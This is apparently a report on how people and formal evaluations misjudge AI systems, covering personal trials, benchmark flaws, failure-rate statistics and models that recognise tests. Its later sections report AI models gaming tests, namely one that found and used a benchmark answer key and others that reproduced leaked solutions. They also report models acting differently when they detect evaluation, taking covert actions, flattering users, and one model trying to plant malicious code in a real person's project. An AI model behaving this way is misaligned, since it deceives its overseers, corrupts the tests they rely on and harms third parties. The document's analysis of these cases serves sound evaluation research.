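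*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) traced errors in predicting AI performance to the assumption that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. The study used 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them, against 67% for the average person, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. Participants nevertheless expected it to do worse on the harder problems, and they lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

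Dreyfuss and Raux then ran an experiment that resembled a long personal trial. In each of 60 rounds, participants gave a problem to either a human or the AI and learned whether the answer was right. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give humans the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, only 55% of participants settled on that policy, and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented the AI as a neutral black box, those figures were 73% and 15%.

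Each group had fewer than 60 members, and the researchers chose success rates that made overuse likely. Still, the participants got more feedback than most users collect, and many missed a pattern that a two-column tally would have revealed.

The same habit can lead people to reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux also showed parents useless answers from a generally accurate parenting chatbot. Some answers misread the question as a person might, and others misread it bizarrely. Of the parents who saw the bizarre answers, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more humanlike ones.

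A newer experiment only partly supports this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents each if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the number of failures rose, but whether the tool had failed on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference.

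People who saw more failures also bid only slightly less. If the success rates in the demonstration carried over, a chance to use the tool was worth 45 cents to people who saw one failure and 25 cents to people who saw five, but their bids differed by only 6 cents instead of 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about their skill may partly explain the small difference. Still, people seem able to watch a system fail half the time without adjusting their reliance on it nearly enough.

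### Misjudging the time it saves

Many people try an AI system to find out whether it makes them faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

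The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%.

The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, so they did not have a poor sense of time in general. But a programmer does each task only once, so she can't compare how long it takes with and without AI. Screen recordings showed that when AI was available, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and sitting idle. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for taking less time.

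An average of this kind is weak evidence about any one task. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the method of averaging. The same data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

The slowdown itself is probably out of date. A follow-up by METR (2026) covers a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (plausible range 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real gain is probably larger. Between 30 and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

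The gap between what people believed and what was measured in the first trial is still a warning, because most claims about time saved come from people's own estimates. In a later survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. The researchers inspected public work by two of the people who reported gains of ten times or more, and were confident that both had overstated them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found no significant time saving from using AI on simple tasks, and the people who worked without it reported less mental effort.

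### Rating the answers that agree

A user can also mistake an agreeable answer for a good one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses 9% higher in quality than those of a model that did not flatter them. They also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

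People notice heavy flattery. One participant in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) said an assistant that agreed with everything and gave compliments was like a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants generally found mildly affirming responses the warmest and effusive ones less warm. But *Be Friendly, Not Friends* also found that users could mistake an assistant's agreement for genuine support of their ideas when its tone was neutral.

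The greater risk in a trial is therefore an ordinary chatbot that agrees with you in ways that are hard to notice. Naveed and Fain (*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions, with instructions to put accuracy first, and with instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. All four versions did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the uninstructed one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

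Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss topics such as the four-day working week, each with one of the four assistants. Participants rated the accuracy-first assistant 3.73 out of 5 for trust on average, compared with 4.26 for the uninstructed one, and found it less respectful and less satisfying. Their ratings of the strongly sycophantic assistant did not differ significantly from those of the uninstructed one.

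The study doesn't show whether users disliked the disagreement itself or its tone, and it measured accuracy and ratings on different tasks. Even so, a user who relied on her impressions would have given a lower rating to the assistant that was least likely to give in to users. She probably couldn't have told the other two apart, so a good impression has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for this fault. Users' ratings had also favoured the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery. Knowing about the problem may not protect users much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), the labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it swayed them.

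### What a personal trial does better than any other route

Despite these weaknesses, only a personal trial tests the user's own task, in her own setting, on the version she will use. A published test may cover translation in general, but the translator can try the chatbot on Portuguese leases with numbered sub-clauses. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) advises anyone describing a model's capabilities to specify the tools, settings and surrounding software, and her trial already uses the ones she will work with.

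A lawyer who tries a system herself chooses the questions, so nobody with something to sell has picked them. She also decides what counts as a mistake. A reviewer might forgive a dropped footnote that would make a contract useless to her client.

Organisations can do the same. The hospital could test its chatbot on old messages, including rambling and incomplete ones, from patients whose diagnoses doctors have since confirmed. An auditor or regulator can run tests too, but has to guess what users will ask.

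### Making a trial more informative

The translator should draw her questions from past work, including several from each kind of text she might give the chatbot, and tally the results for each kind separately. She should include easy texts, since a chatbot that handles a liability clause well may still make mistakes in a letter about parking. If she uses questions whose answers she already knows, she can mark the results without relying on how fluent they sound. It also helps to decide what counts as an error before reading any answers, and to write down how many errors she expects. If she predicts two errors in fifty answers and finds nine, she learns how often the chatbot erred and that she had overestimated it.

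She should keep her opinions out of the questions. Naveed and Fain asked the uninstructed assistant for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without a remark from the user. Adding "I really like" made the feedback more positive in 95% of comparisons, excluding ties, and adding "I wrote" did so in 80%. Even the accuracy-first assistant shifted in about 65% of cases with either remark. Someone seeking advice about a quarrel can describe it again from the other person's side. The researchers did this with 1,591 conflicts, and in 25% of them the uninstructed assistant sided with whoever was telling the story both times.

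Repeating a question in fresh conversations, and rewording it, can expose errors even when the user does not know the right answer. If the chatbot reads a clause as binding the tenant in one conversation and the landlord in the next, at least one reading is wrong. Agreement between the answers is weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

A user can find out whether a chatbot saves time by flipping a coin before each job to decide whether to use it, then timing the whole job, including the checking. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI-drafted brief, which would take 90 minutes to write without AI. One checks it, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, but leaves the wrong figures for someone else to find.

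Lijo also works out when to stop checking. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten minutes to fix it, and 600 minutes to deal with the consequences if it slips through. A minute of checking then has roughly a one-in-five chance of catching an existing error, and catching it saves 590 minutes. That minute is worthwhile if more than one draft in 118, or about 0.85%, contains an error. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below this level, she would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors, so fifty good sentences are far too few to justify stopping. If mistakes had less serious consequences, the threshold would be higher and she would need to check fewer drafts.

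Finally, she should save the questions, the answers and the date, and run the trial again after an update. Some updates are unannounced, so it is worth repeating a few of the questions every month or so. If the chatbot gets a question wrong that it used to get right, she should ask it several more times, since a single failure may be ordinary variation. If it keeps failing, she should go back to checking that kind of text.

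## What formal tests can and cannot show

A formal test, or evaluation, follows the same steps as the translator's trial, except that its makers write the procedure down so that others can repeat it. They define the property they want to measure, write or collect tasks, set up the model, score its answers, and infer from the scores how the model will behave in use. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so people can use it to compare models. The benchmark GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure mathematical reasoning. It consists of school word problems, and a model earns a point when its final answer exactly matches the correct one.

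### Defining the property and choosing the tasks

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the benchmarks included a definition of the property they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Two benchmarks for a contested property such as "harmlessness" may therefore measure different things.

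Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their tasks from easily available data, and only 17% drew any at random from a defined range. Convenient tasks can mislead in ways that are hard to see. For example, the American mathematics examination AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that people can handle on paper. A model that does well on AIME may still fail when the numbers are larger.

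Some benchmarks also measure things their makers did not intend. About 21% of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, so a model that gives the right answer in the wrong format loses the point. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53% came with any evidence that they measured the intended property.

These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also did not cover the private tests that developers run. But the hospital considering a chatbot could check the validity of a single benchmark without a review, by reading twenty of the questions and seeing whether any resemble what its patients write.

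### Setting up the model

The right test set-up depends on what the tester wants to know. A hospital should test a chatbot with its filters and refusals in place, since patients will use it that way. Someone investigating whether the model could help make a weapon needs them switched off. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that such safeguards can hide how capable the underlying model is.

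Small settings can also affect test scores. A model normally picks its words partly at random, and testers sometimes switch this randomness off to get steadier scores. Miller (2024) advises against this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* because it can change the expected score. Suppose a model is answering true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right ranges evenly from one third on the hardest to certainty on the easiest. Its expected score is 67%. Without randomness, it always gives its likelier answer, so it correctly answers every question where its chance of being right was above one half, and it scores 75%. That score overstates how well the model will perform for customers who use it with randomness on.

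### Scoring the answers

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard programming benchmark, shows how hard scoring can be. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real software project. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and then hidden tests check the result. Three experts reviewed every task before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description did not give that name. A programmer who fixed the fault correctly but chose another name would have failed.

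That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the set. A model with no prior knowledge of the solutions was therefore unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Bad marking probably accounted for most of the remaining gap between the leading models and a perfect score.

Some models had prior knowledge of the benchmark's tasks. The tasks and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. When OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, all three reproduced details of solutions they should not have seen. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

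OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks in one review, and engineers counted 249 in another. OpenAI has an interest in how benchmarks rank its models, but an outsider's audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

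The faults distort scores in both directions. Overly strict tests and vague or misleading descriptions make models look worse than they are, while tests that check too little let unfinished work pass. The top score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

A test score that understates a model's ability may lead a buyer to pass over a useful product. The same error is more dangerous when the test is used to judge whether a model has become capable enough to do harm. OpenAI tracks programming ability partly to judge this, and a benchmark that rejects correct solutions would make a model seem safer than it is.

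### What a clean run proves

Suppose that all these steps have gone well, and the model has completed n independent trials without a failure. Its failure rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such runs would have included at least one failure. The same rule gives the 352 error-free drafts that the user of a writing assistant needed before she could stop checking, since 3 / 352 is about 0.85%.

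| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at ten million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million | 10 |

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to a statistical paper of 1934. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites medical researchers who urged doctors in 1995 to report an upper bound for complications that had not yet occurred. AI developers could report such a bound for failures at no cost. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that readers cannot work out the bound if a developer reports "0% failures" without the number of trials.

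A clean run, meaning a test with no failures, is more reassuring when a bad system would fail often. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the effect for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If an unsafe model would comply with 1% of them and an acceptable one with 0.5%, a clean run is almost 14 times as likely for the acceptable model. This raises confidence that the model is acceptable from 50% to 93%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run is only 1.3 times as likely for the acceptable model, and confidence rises from 50% to 56%.

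A single failure has to be read in the same way. At the higher pair of rates, one harmful answer in 520 favours the acceptable model, because an unsafe one would have given about five. At the lower pair, the same result favours the unsafe model, and it is stronger evidence than a clean run would have been. Kaur, who works for a security company's research laboratory, assumed these rates, and real ones are mostly unknown. The arithmetic is easy to check, though. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the paper's eight test sets has 2,100.

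Developers also face failures they have not thought of. A developer who finds a fault can fix it and continue testing, but she then wants to know how likely the next conversation is to produce a new kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on that probability. The bound stays valid however often she checks it, so she can stop testing as soon as it is low enough. Ordinary bounds lose their guarantee when someone checks repeatedly and stops at the first favourable reading, because each check is another chance to get a low reading by luck. The method assumes that the system stays the same, but fixing a fault by retraining changes the system.

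### When a thousand prompts are not a thousand trials

The 3/n rule assumes that the n trials are independent. Suppose a tester writes 40 harmful requests and has a program reword each of them in 25 ways. She has 1,000 prompts, but if the model refuses one wording of a request, it will probably refuse most of the others, so she learns little from each extra wording. If all 25 wordings always got the same result, she would have only 40 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 7% instead of 0.3%.

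Most cases lie between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 25 wordings and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. Dividing 1,000 by 3.4 gives the equivalent of about 294 independent prompts, and the bound rises to about 1%. Kaur describes this as an approximation, but positive correlation certainly raises the bound. Rewording prompts is still a good way to find out how much a model's behaviour depends on wording, but it cannot replace testing new situations.

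The effect is large in real benchmarks. Miller examined DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty, of 0.44 points. Accounting for the shared passages tripled it to 1.34. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, a DROP score was about as precise as a score from 1,000 independent questions. In a benchmark that repeats 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the same correction nearly doubled the standard error.

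Repeated answers to the same prompt cause the same problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2 as an example. Anthropic reported that for four of 328 prompts, the model had given a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. It had collected five responses to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were judged more harmful. The report therefore lacks the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users. Similarly, when a human expert tries to break a model by sending a hundred messages, each building on the last, the whole exchange is a single trial.

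### Whether the tests resemble real use

Even three million independent trials can put an upper bound on the failure rate only for the kind of situation they cover. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice only in Portuguese, testers won't discover this by talking to it in English, however many conversations they run.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular safety benchmark with 9,089 questions from real users. Prompts within the benchmarks were about three times as similar to one another as they were to the real questions. Some of that gap is deliberate, because the benchmark prompts are meant to imitate attacks and most users are not attackers. Nobody seems to have published a large collection of real attacks that could be used to check how realistic the imitations are.

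To test how a model will behave in ordinary use, a developer can draw on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next response. Another model then checks the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers run the same check on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

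The method was good at predicting which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common. When the frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts cover only the kinds that involve content the company forbids. For those, the new method was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%. The method was less good at predicting exact frequencies. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model, although it was usually more accurate where the change was large.

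Its worst error concerned a form of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, for which Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. If the environments had matched, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A realistic sample of questions is therefore not enough if the set-up is unrealistic.

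The method also cannot detect very rare behaviour. The researchers aimed to find new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least 0.003% of cases. At ten million conversations a day, a failure just below that threshold could happen nearly 300 times daily.

### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

Recording only whether a model failed throws information away. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still comply once in every million attempts at the same prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and they use it to predict failures that have not yet occurred:

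1. They take a small sample of prompts and measure each one's elicitation probability, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible words or by collecting many answers.
2. They keep the ten highest values, since most of the risk comes from the worst prompts.
3. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the number of prompts it takes to find one that bad.
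4. They extend the line to the number of prompts they expect after release.

To see what the line implies, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the method assumes that it shrinks by a quarter with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, about 1 in 32,000, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 2,400.

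Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their experiments on the single worst prompt, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. The average error in those experiments was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the factor-of-ten range must have been far off.

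That makes the method more useful for warning of a risk than for ruling one out. If it predicts a risk of 1 in 2,400, a developer has good reason to investigate, even if the model has refused every prompt so far. A low forecast is less reassuring, because the experiments extrapolated at most a thousandfold, while popular models answer billions of prompts. The test prompts also always came from the same source as the prompts they were meant to predict, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails.

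### What the tester has access to

Some of these problems are easier to solve for people who can see more than the model's answers. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a fourth kind of access, to material outside the model.

| Access | What the tester gets | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Estimating failure rates by repeated sampling |
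| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible word | More precise scores, and cheaper forecasts of rare failures |
| White-box | The weights and all internal activity, and the ability to retrain the model | Looking for abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out |
| Outside the model | Training data, logs, source code and internal documents | Checking whether the model has seen the test, and sampling real use |

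Grey-box access can greatly reduce the number of questions a test needs. In one of Miller's examples, using the probability of the right answer instead of a single sampled answer removes two thirds of the variance in the score. A tester who can only query the model would need three times as many questions to be as precise.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders rarely if ever receive training data, access to a model's internals or even basic documents about its training. Developers worry about leaks, with some reason, since the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size. Charnock and colleagues think precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, could deal with most of the risk. The European Union's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

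OpenAI researchers acknowledge that privacy usually prevents developers from sharing real conversations with outsiders. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) therefore looked at whether outside evaluators could use a public collection of chats instead. Williams and colleagues report that predictions from this collection were weaker but still informative.

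Evaluators also run short of time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days for testing OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A voluntary standard for evaluators says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio tested less than it had planned. Its result may be accurate for what it covered, but a reader who sees only that an outside organisation tested the model will assume the testing covered more.

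Auditors need people who can explain a company's documents to them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors achieve as little with a million documents as with none, and that they most need to talk to the staff.

### How far results carry beyond the test

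In September 2026, professional AI evaluators were cautious about what their results show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative about situations outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. A chatbot has one source of behaviour to test, but a group of AI agents using tools and exchanging messages has many, and each adds variation.

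They still saw some value in the tests. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems are not pursuing long-term goals beyond the task they are working on. Conrad Stosz of the research organisation Transluce counted evaluations among the industry's best evidence about safety, although he saw no simple way to say whether there are enough of them. Their confidence seems reasonable when testers have looked for a behaviour in many different settings, but much less so when it rests on a single score.

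OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked on tasks for long periods. When staff began to use it, it failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited use.

Chiodo told Krywko that auditors cannot trust test environments alone, partly because a model may detect them, and also need to sample its behaviour when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real conversations does not help anyone anticipate problems. OpenAI's experience supports both points, because the tests missed the failures and the staff found them only when they occurred.

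## Systems that recognise a test

A driving examiner passes a candidate on the assumption that he will drive in much the same way when she is not in the car. Every test of behaviour, however large, rests on this assumption. If a system can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, asking more questions of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves during tests.

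Test recognition occurs when a model detects that someone is evaluating it rather than using it. The literature calls this evaluation awareness, but it does not require consciousness. The model only has to respond to features that distinguish tests from ordinary requests.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American regulators used to measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, with its wheels turning on rollers, and Volkswagen's diesel cars passed. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, while the third car mostly stayed within it.

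In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in some Volkswagen cars detected the conditions of a laboratory test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls in full only during the test. Volkswagen said that about 11 million of its cars worldwide had the software.

A car with software that recognised the laboratory test passed it as reliably as a clean car did. A pass therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it was no evidence that a car was clean, and a thousand more passes would have added none. Road measurements could distinguish the two kinds of car.

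The comparison with AI has limits. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise a test, whereas a model may learn to respond to signs of a test without anyone intending it. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, for instance if it treats the people in the test as simulated and therefore impossible to harm.

### Measuring the difference

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give the gap between test and use a definition:

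ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is the rate at which a model shows some behaviour under test-like conditions, and P_D is its rate under conditions that resemble ordinary use. The tasks and scoring must be the same in both conditions, or a change in scoring will look like a change in behaviour. Each behaviour has its own differential between the two rates, so a model might have a large one for deception and none for arithmetic.

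In the paper's example, a test finds that a model schemes, meaning that it covertly works against its instructions, in 5% of cases. The developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%, which is false if the rate in use is more than 5 percentage points above the rate in the test. Suppose other evidence suggests a differential of −20 points, meaning that the rate in use is 20 points higher than in the test. The rate in use would then be 25%, and the claim would be false even though the model seemed to pass comfortably.

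A model's average score across tests and real use cannot show whether it behaves differently in the two. A model that behaves well in every test and never in use would score 50% over an equal mix of both conditions, and so would a model that behaves well half the time in each.

Vishwarupe and colleagues then work out which kinds of claim an evaluation can still support once there is evidence of a gap.

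| Claim | Example | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour can occur | The model can find a certain kind of software flaw | The claim stands for the conditions tested |
| The rate in use is no higher than in the test | Users will see no more errors than testers did | The claim stands if the test provokes more errors than ordinary use does |
| The rate in use is about the same as in the test | The model misleads 3% of users | The claim is weaker, though knowing the direction of the gap gives a limit on one side |
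| The rate in use stays below a threshold | The model schemes in at most 10% of cases | The claim may be false although the model passed |

In March 2026, Anthropic reported an incident in which Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and inferred from the form of the questions that it was probably being tested. It identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it. Its score describes what it achieved under those conditions, but is a poor guide to how often it would find an obscure fact for a customer, because there would be no answer key to find.

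Sometimes nobody can construct a fair comparison, because the task exists only as a test. In those cases, the paper classes the claim as undetermined and treats it as weakened until someone supplies more evidence. The paper measured no differentials, and the 20 points in its example are invented. But its rules are mostly logic, and they hold whatever causes the differential.

### Telling a test from ordinary use

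In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) examined whether models can recognise tests. They assembled 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, then asked 12 models questions about each one, such as whether the purpose was to get a task done or to measure the model. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers did better than its predecessors.

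Part of this may come from the models recognising who wrote a transcript. In a separate comparison, they tended to judge real conversations with Claude as more natural than those with GPT or Gemini, and the writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in their judgements. The choice of questions could also change a model's score by up to 0.08. The researchers tried to correct for both effects.

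Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on recognition, reasoning that a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Even a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider during a task whether it is being tested.

### Suspicion in words and suspicion left out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers search it for remarks about being tested. Developers report the results in system cards, their published accounts of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. According to Li and colleagues, the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a rate of about 9% in one evaluation of the later Claude Opus 4.7. These figures come from different tests, so they do not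 show a trend.

A model can comment on being tested so often that it ruins the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one leading model for this reason.

When a model mentions less often that it is being tested, it may be recognising fewer tests, or it may be recognising them without writing anything about it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* with figures from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 11.0% of cases, and the newer Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. But when the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified the evaluation 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time.

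Heidari and her co-authors looked for this silent recognition in six open-weight models, whose internal activity anyone can examine. They compared the activity produced by prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In every model, this difference also helped to separate real conversations from benchmark questions, with a score above 0.7 at the model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign of suspicion. The internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain such a sign, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model.

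Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own models with a different technique. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the company detected internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and in 16% of a destructive coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations. Neither study shows that recognising a test changed how the models behaved.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

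The most direct evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour comes from an experiment that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions, such as withholding information the user needed. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the training also made the models reason more about being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed that reasoning and rarer when they inserted it.

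Because the researchers altered the reasoning themselves, this is evidence of causation, not just correlation. At least part of the improvement depended on the models recognising the test. The trained models might not behave as badly in ordinary use as they did with the reasoning suppressed, since ordinary use differs from a test in many other ways. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement lasts.

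Other studies have found much smaller effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. They also cite work from 2025 in which the effect of recognition varied in size and even direction between models. These results do not contradict the OpenAI and Apollo experiment, which used different models and measured covert actions. But they mean that a tester who finds that a model recognises a test cannot assume that this has distorted her results, and has to measure the difference for the model and behaviour in question.

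### A real person mistaken for part of a test

In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an unrelated software project. The model described the project's maintainer, a real person, as simulated.

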